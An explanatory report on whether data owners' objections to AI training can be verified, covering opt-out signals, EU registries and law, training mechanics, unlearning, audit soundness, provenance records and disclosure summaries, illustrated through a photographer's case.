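# Whether data owners' preferences can be verifiably honored after a model is trained

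## What data owners ask for and what it means to check it

Generative AI models, which produce text or images on request, learn from very large collections of material made by or describing other people. Some of those people object. A *data owner* is anyone with a recognized claim over training data: a copyright holder, a person the data describes, or a contributor who supplied it on agreed terms. Developers can respect an objection in four main ways. The first is to follow an *opt-out*, an owner's statement that nobody may use the data for AI training. A *registry* is a list of such statements. The second is to keep a *provenance record*, which documents where training data came from, on what terms, and which model used it. The third is to try to remove the data from the model, and the fourth is to add an *output filter*, which blocks or changes what the model produces. Usually, only the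 developer can know whether any of these has been done.

Opt-outs put the work of objecting on the owner, and many owners dislike that. The British government once favored an opt-out plan. More than 10,000 people answered its consultation, and 3% supported the plan, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK government puts brakes on opt-out copyright exemption for AI* (2026). People who answer consultations are not a fair sample of all data owners. In March 2026 the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the government "no longer has a preferred option".

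### How a photograph ends up in a model

The German photographer Robert Kneschke is suing LAION, a non-profit association that compiles open datasets for AI training. LAION used a program to download one of his pictures from a stock agency's website, although the site's terms barred "automated programs", according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *Higher Regional Court Hamburg Confirms AI Training was Permitted (Kneschke v. LAION)*. Kneschke lost in two Hamburg courts. Germany's Federal Court of Justice heard the case on 3 September 2026, as Deutschlandfunk reported in *Urheberrecht* (2026), and its ruling is due on 17 December, according to Zeitgeistish's *Fotos für KI-Training* (2026).

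*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes how LAION collected its pictures and their descriptions. LAION started from Common Crawl, a public archive that saves copies of about three billion web pages roughly every month. Its software searched the code of those pages for pictures with "alt-text", the short description that a screen reader speaks aloud to blind users, and stored each picture's web address with its description. About 300 small rented computers then downloaded the pictures. An existing model, CLIP, scored how well each description fitted its picture, and the software removed the poor matches, about 90% of some 50 billion pairs, leaving just under six billion.

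LAION released a table of addresses, descriptions and scores, without the pictures. Anyone who wants to train on the set has to download the pictures from the original sites, so each user has a separate copy. This arrangement also makes it unclear who is responsible for removing a picture. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that a person who found their own medical records through LAION-5B asked for their removal. A member of the LAION team replied that the site hosting the files was responsible, since the curators "are not hosting any of these images". If the photographer's agency takes her pictures down, the links in the table stop working for later users, but earlier users keep the copies they downloaded.

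The best public account of the next stage, training, comes from litigation. The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, which learned from parts of LAION-5B. The High Court of Justice's judgment in *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025) sets out a technical description that both sides accepted. Stability copied the pictures to cloud storage, and from there, batch by batch, into the working memory of the processors that did the training. A model's *weights* are the numbers inside it that determine its outputs, and they start out random. For each picture in a batch, the training program compresses the picture, adds random noise, and has the network predict the noise. It then computes a *gradient*, the small change in the weights that would most improve that prediction. One step of training adds up the gradients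 for the whole batch:

new weights = old weights − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_B)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the error on picture i, B is the number of pictures in the batch, and η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The minus sign is there because, strictly speaking, a gradient points toward more error. The program continues batch by batch until it has used every picture once, and may then start over.

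The photographer's picture therefore adds one term to one sum on each pass through the data. The term is small, and other pictures may push the weights in the opposite direction. But every later step starts from weights that her picture has already shifted, which slightly changes the gradients from other people's pictures too. Nobody can subtract her contribution afterwards, because it no longer exists as a separate quantity. The finished model runs without the training data, and its weights are stored in a separate file. If a developer deletes her photograph from storage, the weights and the model's outputs stay the same. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between removing a stored record and removing the record's influence on a model.

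Some photographs survive in the weights much more fully than others. Stability's expert pointed out that LAION-5B takes up about 220 terabytes, while the weights of the early Stable Diffusion versions take up 3.44 gigabytes. That is little more than half a byte of weights for each of 5.85 billion pictures, or about one and a half bytes if one counts only the pairs with English captions. A model of that size can store some of the pictures but not all of them. The experts on both sides agreed that Stable Diffusion can produce nearly identical copies of training pictures, chiefly those that occur many times in the data and those unlike anything else in it. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) summarizes a 2023 experiment in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues trained 16 models on random halves of CIFAR-10, a standard set of tiny pictures. They generated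 about a million images and found 1,280 different training pictures among them. The average number of bytes per picture is therefore a poor guide to how much of a particular photographer's work a model has stored, especially if one of her pictures has spread across hundreds of websites. Getty had no evidence that the model had memorized any of the works in the suit. Whether weights can legally count as a copy is a separate dispute.

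### Whose picture it is

One photograph can have several data owners, whose claims rest on different laws. Hong and colleagues distinguish the person pictured, the copyright holder, the uploader, and the website's host, who may be four different parties.

Copyright lets its holder control copying, which under the British statute in the Getty case includes electronic storage and even a passing copy in a computer's memory. Data protection law, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, gives people rights over data about them, including a right to have it erased. A contract binds those who agreed to it, such as an agency that received a photographer's pictures on stated terms or a visitor who accepted a website's conditions.

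A single copyright claim can cover many works. Evox Productions, a car-photography company, alleges that Stability AI and two other firms trained on at least 100,000 of its pictures, according to Law360's *Stability And Runway Trained AI On 100K Car Pics, Suit Says*. Claims under data protection law could come from far more people, most of whom don't know they have a claim. Hong and colleagues examined CommonPool, a successor to LAION-5B with 12.8 billion pictures and captions, and found credit card and passport numbers in it. They estimate that at least 136,000 of the images show résumés.

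### Four different requests

"Don't use my pictures" can mean at least four things.

The photographer may want *no further collection*, meaning that crawlers should stop copying her pictures from now on. Websites request this with an opt-out signal, typically robots.txt, a file that lists what crawlers may fetch. She cannot write that file herself because the agency owns the website. The signal also does not affect copies that crawlers have already made. CommonPool draws on web snapshots from 2014 to 2022, and many sites began to restrict AI crawlers only in 2023.

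If she wants *no use in the next model*, developers have to find the copies they already hold and leave them out of the next training run. They can use a registry to learn what to look for and a provenance record to locate it, and deleting the stored files is fully effective here. The main difficulty is knowing whether the data is there. Hugging Face, the platform that distributes CommonPool, offers a tool that lets people search for their data and have it removed, but Hong and colleagues object that it helps only those who already suspect their data is included.

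*No influence on the present model* is a much stronger demand. The weights should be as if her pictures had never been in the data. In the strict version, given by Xue and colleagues, the model must be indistinguishable from one trained only on the remaining data. Training involves chance, so two honest runs differ, and they therefore compare the range of models that training could produce. Retraining without her pictures, called *exact unlearning*, meets this standard but is very expensive. *Approximate unlearning* tries to come close by editing the existing weights. Either way, the developer needs a provenance record good enough to identify her files.

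She may, though, object only to strangers being able to get her pictures out of the model. A developer can meet this request, *no reproduction in outputs*, within days by using an output filter. In the Getty case, Stability blocked the prompts that had allegedly produced infringing images, without changing the model's weights. Getty accepted that this had largely given it what it could have won on that part of its claim, and dropped that part.

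Granting one of these requests does not grant the others. A filter leaves the influence of her photographs in the model. Retraining removes that influence, but Stable Diffusion also accepts an image as a starting point, so a user could still supply one of her photographs and get back something close to it. A developer that says it "respects creators' choices" may have granted any one of the four requests.

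### Sound and complete checks

Suppose the developer tells the photographer that it did not train its model on her pictures. Verifying this claim means running a procedure that ends in "pass" or "fail" and does not depend on trusting the developer. The *auditor* who runs it might be a regulator, a court's expert, a researcher or the photographer herself. A check is *complete* if a developer who complied rarely fails it, and *sound* if a developer who did not comply rarely passes. Either property is easy to achieve alone, since a check can be complete by passing everybody or sound by failing everybody.

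Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, turned this into a definition for claims about training data. An honest report must pass with probability at least 1 − δ₁. Any false report that a developer could feasibly compute, however cleverly constructed, must fail with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Both δ₁ and δ₂ must be far below one half. They acknowledge that their methods are heuristics that do not provably meet this definition. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) describe a scheme in which the trainer keeps a signed log of every training step. They prove that an honest log always passes, and that the chance of a false log passing has an upper limit that depends on how many steps are false.

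The chance of catching a lie depends on how many records are false, which matters a great deal to a single owner. Checks that use little compute work by sampling. If a developer falsified a share *w* of its records and the auditor inspects *k* of them at random, the developer escapes with probability (1 − *w*)ᵏ. With a tenth of the records false, 50 inspections let it escape about once in 200 times. But if the developer lied only about the photographer's 200 pictures in a set of 5.85 billion, an auditor who inspected a million records at random would have about a 3% chance of finding even one of them. Choi and colleagues concede that any check that uses much less compute than the training itself will almost certainly miss a lie about a few items.

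For some purposes this is harmless. *Efficiently Verifiable Proofs of Data Attribution* (2025) deals with claims about how strongly given data influenced a model, and it treats many false results differently from a few. Spot checks catch a developer who falsifies many of the requested results, while a few false ones barely change the estimate. But those few could be the ones about the photographer's pictures, so she needs a check aimed at her own work. Finding a picture in the training record is enough to prove that the developer used it, but proving that the developer did not use it requires a complete record.

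It also matters whether a check is meant to catch developers who try to comply but make mistakes, or developers who deceive. The makers of CommonPool ran a program to blur faces, and Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed at least 100 million. A competent second check finds this kind of failure because nobody is hiding it. A deceptive developer, however, will adapt to the check. Xue and colleagues warn that a provider can publish only the tests its model passed, or exploit known weaknesses in a test to keep the data and still pass. If a method has been shown to work only on cooperative developers' models, its soundness against deceptive developers has therefore not been measured.

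### How far in the auditor can see

The access a developer grants limits what an auditor can establish. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguish four levels of access: black-box, grey-box, white-box and "outside-the-box", meaning the data, code and documents around the model. For training data, a fifth level is worth adding, in which the auditor can rerun parts of the training, as Choi and colleagues propose.

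| Access | What the auditor gets | What it allows in the photographer's case |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only (black-box) | Replies to prompts of the auditor's choice | Trying to make the model reproduce her pictures |
| Some internals (grey-box) | For example, the probabilities behind an output | Finer statistical tests for traces of them |
| Weights (white-box) | The full model, with freedom to probe and retrain it | Studying the model apart from its filters |
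| Training records (outside-the-box) | Data, code, documentation | Searching the declared data for her pictures |
| Training process | Saved stages of the run, and the means to repeat steps | Testing whether the declared data really produced these weights |

The levels of access do not include one another. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that white-box access typically leaves out the training data, so an auditor can have every weight and still have no list of what the model was trained on. Training records without access to the training process are only a more detailed claim by the developer. What Liu and Sharma's scheme can certify depends on the access the auditor has. If the training data and procedure are open to the auditor, the scheme can certify what the developer trained on. If only the weights are open, it can still certify that particular test items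 were not used in training. If people can reach the model only through its outputs, it can certify neither.

Most outsiders can examine only a model's outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), which surveys safety assessments of the leading companies as of December 2025, found that most evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. It proposes a series of assurance levels, of which only the highest are meant to rule out deception by the company. Most of those evaluators had the company's consent, and a photographer with a grievance can hardly expect more access unless a court orders it. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* stresses that black-box access yields direct evidence about the system people actually use. But Casper and colleagues note that it gives no way to examine a filter separately from the model behind it. If the photographer asks the model for her picture of a harbor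 at dusk and gets a different harbor, the developer may have retrained without her pictures or blocked the prompt, or the model may never have memorized that picture.

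## Opt-out signals and registries

An opt-out works only if a developer's software finds it and acts on it before training begins. A photographer can write the opt-out into her picture files, enter it in a registry that developers consult, or ask the operator of the website that shows her pictures to declare it there. The method determines who can declare the opt-out and whether it survives when somebody copies the picture.

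### Signals on the website

Most opt-outs are in robots.txt. A well-behaved crawler requests this file first, looks for the rules addressed to its own name, and skips whatever they forbid. A site that wants to keep out two crawlers and also objects to AI training in general might publish this:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: CCBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: *
Content-Signal: search=yes, ai-train=no
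Allow: /
```

GPTBot is OpenAI's crawler, and CCBot collects pages for Common Crawl. Cloudflare, a company that delivers and protects web pages for other sites, introduced the "Content-Signal" line in 2025. The line specifies a purpose instead of a crawler, so the owner doesn't have to add a rule for every new crawler.

The TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) uses terms from European copyright law, where *text and data mining* (TDM) means the automated analysis of digital works. A website's owner can use a separate file, the header that the server sends with each page, or the page's own code to declare whether TDM rights are reserved. Open Future's *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), a think tank's reply to the European Commission, describes limited uptake, mostly among news publishers close to the protocol's development.

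The best recent count of AI-training opt-outs is in *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026), which covers 3,445,751 working sites under the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German national domains, crawled in October 2026. Of these sites, 45,837 (1.3%) opted out, and the share ranged from 0.70% of German sites to 3.82% of Czech sites. In every country, more than 93% of the opt-outs relied mainly on robots.txt, and at most 1.73% relied on TDMRep.

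Many of the owners had not made the choice themselves. A single template from Shoptet, a company that hosts online shops, produced 78% of the Czech opt-outs. In archived copies of 25 Shoptet shops, Lawenda found that the opt-out line had appeared on 23 of them between August and September 2026. The signal is on 60% to 95% of sites where the platform opts out by default, but on at most 2.1% where owners have to switch it on. Lawenda calls this "delegated consent". It makes the number of opt-outs a poor measure of how many people object, since some shopkeepers have opted out without knowing it and many other owners have never seen the setting.

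Photographers who sell through an agency also depend on it to opt out for them. In the Kneschke case, the Hamburg appeal court treated the agency's opt-out as the photographer's own because the agency was his licensee.

The signals also often cover only some crawlers. Among sites that block crawlers by name, 20% to 42%, depending on the country, list only one company's crawlers, and only 18% to 53% block CCBot. A site that blocks GPTBot but allows CCBot still ends up in a public archive that any developer can download. Some companies also use the same crawler for search and for training. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare's description of the resulting choice for a small site, which is to allow AI training or become harder to find.

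### Signals in the file

A rule on one website doesn't cover copies on other sites, so photographers have long written their names and terms into the picture file. The usual format comes from IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. CEPIC, whose member agencies sell picture licenses, wants the European Commission to recognize IPTC metadata as a valid opt-out, arguing that it has been embedded in pictures for more than 20 years. C2PA, a newer standard that records where a file came from, can carry a similar statement.

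Opt-outs stored in a picture's metadata are weak because software can remove the metadata as easily as it can copy the picture. Open Future considers C2PA mature but warns that its statements can be stripped once a file leaves a controlled environment. A study for the EU's intellectual property office also found rights metadata incomplete, inconsistent or inaccessible in practice, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The EUIPO's Metadata Mapping Study*.

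### A registry of fingerprints

A registry can avoid this problem by recognizing the work from its content. The Commission ordered a feasibility study of such a registry in 2025. *EU study backs copyright registry pilot for AI training opt-outs* (Preiss, 2026) reported that the study found an EU-wide system feasible and proposed a pilot, in which a central search tool would link to industry or national bodies that handle registrations.

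Wolters Kluwer's *TDM registry*, a commentary that favors such registries, describes how a photographer can register an opt-out. She first uses a free program to compute an International Standard Content Code (ISCC) from her picture, which she can do in her browser without uploading it. The code's layers include a fingerprint of what the picture looks like, and others cover its descriptive metadata, its meaning and the exact bytes of the file. She then creates a registry record under that code and attaches her opt-out.

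A developer's software computes the code in the same way for each picture it obtains, sends the code to the registry, and drops the picture if the registry reports an opt-out. A byte-level code no longer matches after even the smallest edit, but the content fingerprint changes only slightly when someone compresses or crops the picture, so near matches count as well. Her opt-out therefore covers copies on websites she doesn't know about, and she can change it in one place. The study also describes a simpler service that lists whole websites for crawlers to avoid, without using fingerprints.

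Near matches bring errors. Suppose a developer checks 10 billion items, and the software wrongly matches one item in a million. It then discards 10,000 items that nobody had opted out. The developer would hardly notice the loss, though an owner who wanted to be included might. But one in a million is a demanding target, because the software compares every item with every entry in the registry:

false matches ≈ N × R × p

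Here N is the number of items, R is the number of entries, and p is the chance that two unrelated works match. With 10 million entries, p must be about one in ten trillion to keep false matches down to 10,000.

Whether that is achievable depends on how much alteration the software tolerates. If a fingerprint has 64 bits, and the bits of unrelated works agree only by chance, like coin tosses, then allowing up to three differing bits makes p about 2.4 × 10⁻¹⁵, or roughly 240 false matches in the whole exercise. Allowing up to eight, to catch heavier edits, raises p to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ and the false matches to about 28 million. Longer fingerprints would help, but real pictures would probably produce more false matches than these estimates suggest, because photographs of similar subjects, such as sunsets, look alike.

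Misses are the greater risk for the photographer. If one of her pictures has spread to 300 sites and the software recognizes each copy with 99% probability, the chance that it misses at least one is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

The registry would not "adjudicate ownership" either, according to passages of the study quoted in Pinsent Masons' *AI opt-out registry for content creators backed in new study*. Someone could therefore register another person's pictures, though the study discusses how to handle disputes. *EU Commission publishes feasibility study on TDM right reservation registry*, from the scholarly publishers' trade association STM, warns that the system would be expensive to build and maintain and would leave open whether AI companies comply. The concern about compliance is correct and applies equally to every signal described so far. The Commission has not yet decided on the pilot.

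### What European law requires

In the EU, an opt-out can have legal force. Under Article 4 of the 2019 copyright directive, anyone may copy works they can lawfully access for text and data mining, unless the rightsholder has "expressly reserved" that use "in an appropriate manner, such as machine-readable means" for online material.

The directive is older than today's chatbots, and the Court of Justice has yet to rule on whether Article 4 covers training them. A Hungarian publisher's case against Google put the question before the court. In *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*, written to advise the court before it decides, Szpunar (2026) regarded the questions about training as hypothetical because he found nothing to support the assumption that Google had trained its Gemini models on the publisher's articles. He discussed the questions anyway. The publisher's difficulty is typical, and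 an owner who cannot show that a developer used the work may never get to argue about the opt-out.

National laws also differ on what counts as a valid opt-out. According to Lawenda's survey, German law accepts only a machine-readable opt-out for works online, Polish law also requires metadata, and Slovak law specifies no form. In Kneschke's case, the Hamburg trial court suggested that a sentence in ordinary language might count as machine-readable, but the appeal court called the point disputed. In a case about a news monitoring service, an Amsterdam court found a robots.txt file insufficient because it excluded only certain AI crawlers, so an agency that blocks only GPTBot might fail the same test.

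Since August 2025, Article 53(1)(c) of the EU's AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. The European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) gives August 2026 as the date when its AI Office gained effective enforcement powers, and confirms that the office supervises all such providers, including those that have not signed the voluntary Code of Practice.

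Companies that sign the Code accept Measure 1.3, which mainly requires their crawlers to follow robots.txt and to respect certain other machine-readable protocols. A protocol qualifies if a recognized standards organization has adopted it, or if it is state of the art, widely adopted by rightsholders, and generally agreed in a process that the EU facilitates.

The commitments cover crawling by a signatory or on its behalf. Measure 1.3 states only that ordinary copyright law still applies to material scraped by third parties. A developer could therefore keep these commitments while training on an old dataset that somebody else collected. That training might still break the law, even if the developer's own crawlers had always followed robots.txt.

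### The list nobody has agreed

The Commission planned to implement the second commitment by publishing a list of protocols. In December 2025 it opened a consultation on seven candidates, including TDMRep and C2PA, and planned two workshops, the second to reach general agreement. The first took place on 2 June 2026. Participants disagreed so widely that the Commission postponed the second, according to *Copyright & AI* (2026), an article from the Disruptive Competition Project, which is an outlet of the technology industry's trade association CCIA. Lawenda reports that no list had appeared by October.

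The article mainly argues that none of the seven protocols is fit for purpose, and that requiring flawed ones would raise costs and fragment the web. It objects that file metadata is routinely stripped and cannot reliably show who owns a work. It also objects that TDMRep came from French publishers working through a community group, without the balanced governance of a standards body. The article represents a side that would benefit if the list stayed short. Still, Open Future, which wants effective opt-outs, makes the same point about stripping, and Lawenda's figures make it hard to call TDMRep "widely adopted", at least outside the news business.

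The industry's complaint about the process is weaker, because the Commission's invitation offered a place to every model provider that had signed the Code. The Commission did exclude technology trade associations from the workshops while admitting those of rightsholders, and the article concludes that AI developers were underrepresented.

Rightsholders also disagree among themselves. CEPIC wants IPTC metadata on the list, while STM's members doubt that better signals will change how companies behave. Creative Commons, which publishes licenses for free sharing, supports both a common standard and an EU registry (*Key Issues*, 2026). Some AI companies would also rather keep the opt-out than have something stricter replace it. In *The Battle for Data*, a policy brief that Meta paid for, Biga (2026) defends the opt-out as more balanced than a duty to license every item, provided that opt-outs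 are standardized and machine-readable.

CCIA's outlet would leave the matter to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which standardized robots.txt, but the IETF's working group on AI preferences has not agreed either. The group's final call for comments on an earlier draft did not produce consensus, so its chairs cut the contested terms, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026) of a March meeting. That summary is AI-generated, and the group does not treat it as authoritative. The group had set August 2026 as its target for a proposed standard.

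*A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) is still a draft, and it states that its contents "DO NOT REFLECT CONSENSUS". The draft has shrunk to two categories, "train-ai" and "search", and an owner can allow or disallow each one or leave it unstated. If an application receives conflicting statements about the same picture, the stricter one applies. Keller also wrote Open Future's reply to the Commission.

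Even a finished standard would leave compliance to the recipient. Keller and Thomson write that the specification does not ensure anyone follows a preference, and that "preferences are not a security mechanism". They add that a line in robots.txt shows only that a server sent it. An auditor who finds an opt-out there covering a photo cannot tell whether the photographer, her agency or the hosting company wanted it.

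Britain has backed away from basing its law on opt-out tools. The government once favored letting developers train on any work they could lawfully access unless its owner had opted out, and officials considered a "do not train" registry as one way for owners to opt out. Respondents to the consultation objected that individuals and small firms could not opt out every copy of every work on every platform. The government also worried that existing tools were not standardized and could not express detailed choices. It is now gathering more evidence, according to Pinsent Masons.

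### Objecting to the use of personal data

Copyright opt-outs do not help a person who appears in a photograph but does not own its copyright. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, that person can object when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" as the legal ground for using their personal data. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests.

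The largest test of this right in AI training so far began in April 2025, when Meta announced that it would train on public posts and comments by adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU. Training would start on 27 May, and users could object through a form. A German consumer organization sought an injunction, but the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused it a few days before the start date, taking into account that users could object or make their posts private.

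Meta's objection form suits a company that stores users' data by account, because the company can exclude the posts of any account that objects. The form works much less well for a person whose face or name appears in someone else's public post. Meta would first have to recognize them there, and it told users that it might still process such material after an objection. Users who file the form also cannot see whether Meta excluded their posts from training.

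In November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the regulation as part of a wider package on digital rules. The amendment, which is still pending, would confirm that companies may rely on legitimate interests to develop AI, and in return would give people an unconditional right to object. Companies could then no longer refuse an objection by citing overriding grounds, but the amendment would not give people a way to check whether their objection had been honored.

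### What crawlers do, and what an auditor can see

*Consent in Crisis* (Longpre, Mahari and colleagues, 2024) tracked robots.txt rules across the websites behind three large training datasets. Between April 2023 and April 2024, restrictions on AI crawlers went from covering almost none of the text in those datasets to covering more than 5%, and more than a quarter of the text from the most actively maintained sites. This rapid growth strengthened the case for measuring whether crawlers obey the restrictions, which these figures do not do.

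Some of the newer figures on compliance with robots.txt cover page fetchers, which visit a site when a chatbot user asks a question, rather than the training crawlers that collect pages in bulk. In 2026, TollBit, a company that sells publishers tools for charging AI bots, found that 15% of AI page fetchers in Europe reached forbidden addresses, according to the marketing trade publication PPC Land. OpenAI says in its documentation that robots.txt rules may not apply to its page fetcher because a user triggers it, and Perplexity takes the same view. Anthropic says all three of its bots follow the file. TollBit's figure therefore partly reflects disagreement about what robots.txt covers, and it reveals little about the collection of training data.

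Lawenda collected his data for another purpose, but they provide a better test of whether one important training crawler, Common Crawl's CCBot, obeys robots.txt. He compared a random sample of 10,000 registered Slovak domains with the list of sites that Common Crawl had recently recorded. Of the working sites on the list, 0.35% had a rule against CCBot, compared with 2.75% of those missing from it. Cloudflare offers its customers a ready-made robots.txt file that blocks CCBot, and 46 of the 47 sites in the sample that used it were missing from the list. One would expect this pattern if CCBot obeys robots.txt, but the evidence is indirect because most of the missing sites had no such rule and were absent for other reasons.

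Website owners can also check directly whether crawlers obey their robots.txt files. Cloudflare's *New Robots.txt tab for tracking crawler compliance* (2025) describes a tool that lists each crawler that requested a forbidden page, with its operator, the page, the rule it broke and the number of violations. An auditor with these logs can show that a named crawler broke the rules, using archived copies of robots.txt to establish what the rules were at the time. If the EU builds its registry, the operator could keep a similar log of which developers queried it and when.

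A log that shows no violations is much weaker evidence than one that does. A crawler can visit under a false name or pose as an ordinary browser. More importantly, the developer may never have needed to visit the agency's site, because it could have obtained the photographs from Common Crawl, a public dataset, a business partner or a fan's blog. Nearly every developer that complied would pass a check of the logs, so the check is close to complete in the sense defined earlier. But it is not sound, because a developer that trained on copies from elsewhere would also pass.

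Registry queries have the same weakness. A developer could submit the codes for only half its collection, or submit all of them and train on the matches anyway. To rule this out, the auditor would need to know what went into the training run, either from reliable training records or from traces in the finished model. One source of such traces is a *canary*, a unique random item that an owner plants in the data before training.

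### Earlier registries, and opt-outs that come too late

Developers and start-ups have tried voluntary registries. The best known was the Do Not Train registry of Spawning, a start-up that also let artists search for their work in LAION-5B. In December 2022 Stability AI said it would leave works registered with Spawning out of the training data for Stable Diffusion 3. Owners submitted several million entries, but Open Future reports that by January 2026 the registry seemed to be unmaintained and was no longer publicly accessible. The same had happened to ai.txt, Spawning's file similar to robots.txt. While the registry is offline, developers cannot consult it before training new models, and outsiders cannot use it to check how developers treated its entries in the past.

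In May 2024, OpenAI announced Media Manager, a tool that would let creators tell the company what they owned and whether it could train on their work. OpenAI aimed to have it ready by 2025 but missed that date.

BigCode, an open project led by Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow, collected openly licensed code from GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, in a dataset called The Stack. Its tool "Am I in The Stack" let programmers look up which of their projects the dataset contained by GitHub username and ask for their removal. BigCode left those projects out of later versions, and its terms required people who had downloaded The Stack to move to the newest usable version. The tool worked because the dataset was public and every file had a username attached, whereas most commercial developers keep their training data secret and photographs on the open web have no username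 attached. Outsiders could confirm that a project had disappeared from the new version of The Stack, but not that everyone had deleted the old one.

Even a well-run registry cannot change a model that has already been trained. Suppose a crawler copies a photographer's pictures in March, a developer finishes training a model on them in May, and she opts out in June. Her opt-out can keep the pictures out of the next training run, but the model from May stays the same. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (2026) also raises this objection.

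An opt-out made after crawling affects the next model only if the developer checks again. Measure 1.3 ties its commitments to crawling, so a company that queries robots.txt in March and reuses the stored pictures two years later might never see an opt-out added that June. A registry would let the developer recheck the whole stored collection before each training run, which robots.txt alone does not provide for. The developer would have to query the registry every time and know which stored files it was about to use.

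## Records of what a model was trained on

To leave the photographer's pictures out of its next model, a developer has to find them among billions of stored files. If she later accuses the developer of using them, somebody has to work out which of its models were trained on them. Both tasks need a provenance record that connects the owner, the item, the permission to use it, the version of the *corpus* (the whole collection of training data) that contained it, the training run that used that version, and the released model.

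### Where the chain breaks

The link between an item and its owner is often the first information lost. When a fan reposts an owner's picture on a blog, the crawler records the blog's address and the date, neither of which identifies the owner. A content fingerprint can link the copy back to the owner, but only if somebody has registered the original.

Developers also acquire more data than they use. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a suit by book authors, the court found that Anthropic had downloaded over seven million books from pirate sites and later bought and scanned millions of printed ones. *Generative artificial intelligence* (2026), a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of a state bill, says that Anthropic did not train on every copy and kept some for possible future use. A list of downloads would therefore include books that no model was trained on. Filtering, such as LAION's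 removal of poor matches, further reduces the data used. A useful record has to identify the exact version of the corpus left after filtering.

Synthetic data causes the opposite error. Suppose a developer has a model write a long description of the photographer's harbor picture, trains a new model on the description, and deletes the picture. The new corpus doesn't contain her picture, and its records list a model as the source. If the developer bought those descriptions or collected them from a competitor's chatbot, it may never have had records linking them to her.

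Many developers also start from someone else's finished model and train it further, so a developer can keep perfect records of the data it added and still know nothing about the data used to train the original model. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted 1,922,385 models on Hugging Face. The original model was named for about 30% of them, but any training dataset was named for only 7.1%.

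### What license audits found

In the best-known audit of permissions, *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023), legal and AI experts traced the sources and licenses of 1,858 text datasets in 44 collections used for *fine-tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions. They found that on popular hosting sites more than 70% of licenses were missing and error rates were above 50%. They also built a public tool that lets developers filter datasets by license. The audit covered what dataset makers had stated about their own collections, so it could not establish whether each person whose writing ended up in a dataset had agreed.

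Newer audits trace licenses through later stages of reuse. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (2025) linked datasets to models and models to nearly 140,000 software projects, and found that about a third of the steps from model to application dropped restrictive license terms. A photographer's non-commercial condition can be lost this way without anyone deciding to ignore it.

*Permissive-Washing* found no license file in 96.5% of 3,338 datasets and 93.4% of 6,664 models. A dataset without a license file can still have a license label on its web page, but *Don't Trust the Label* (2026) points out that uploaders write those labels themselves. It also warns that audits can only follow the 7.1% of models with declared training data, and that nobody knows whether the rest are better or worse. These studies mostly don't cover the largest commercial models, so data owners depend on disclosure laws or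 a lawsuit for those.

### What disclosure laws let an owner find out

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content on an official template. The duty has applied to new models, including open-source ones, since 2 August 2025. Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 and may leave gaps if they explain why the information is missing or too burdensome to retrieve, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

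The template lists training data by source. Large providers have to list the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped, measured by the amount of content. Small and medium-sized ones list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. Pinsent Masons explain that providers need only give a general description of private datasets obtained from third parties without a commercial license from the rightsholders, unless the datasets are publicly known. So the photographer might find her agency's domain in a summary, but she couldn't tell from it whether the corpus included her pictures. If the developer got them from a fan's small blog, even the domain would probably be missing.

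In practice she would not find the domain either. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for summaries when enforcement began in August 2026 and reported its results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026). It found 39 and judged that about 20 more models should have had one. It gave most of the summaries a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. No provider had named the websites it crawled, although the template asks for them. Most providers listed Common Crawl without stating which of its dated releases they had used, so an owner could not check whether a page was in that release. The lab's running tally, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since reached 80 summaries, with 46 models still lacking one.

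The grades come from researchers who campaign for fuller disclosure and who designed the grading scheme themselves. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the scheme in detail. Whatever one thinks of the grading, the domain lists are missing from the documents. The template is not too hard to complete. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (2026) reports that when the same researchers graded the first five summaries, four passed, and the one for Apertus, an open Swiss model, got top marks throughout. Small open projects do have an easier task, because they have less to hide from competitors.

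The EU's AI Office is investigating compliance and can impose fines. It can check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether a particular work was in the training data, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *AI models must now set out training-data provenance*. An owner who goes to court still has to prove that the provider used their work.

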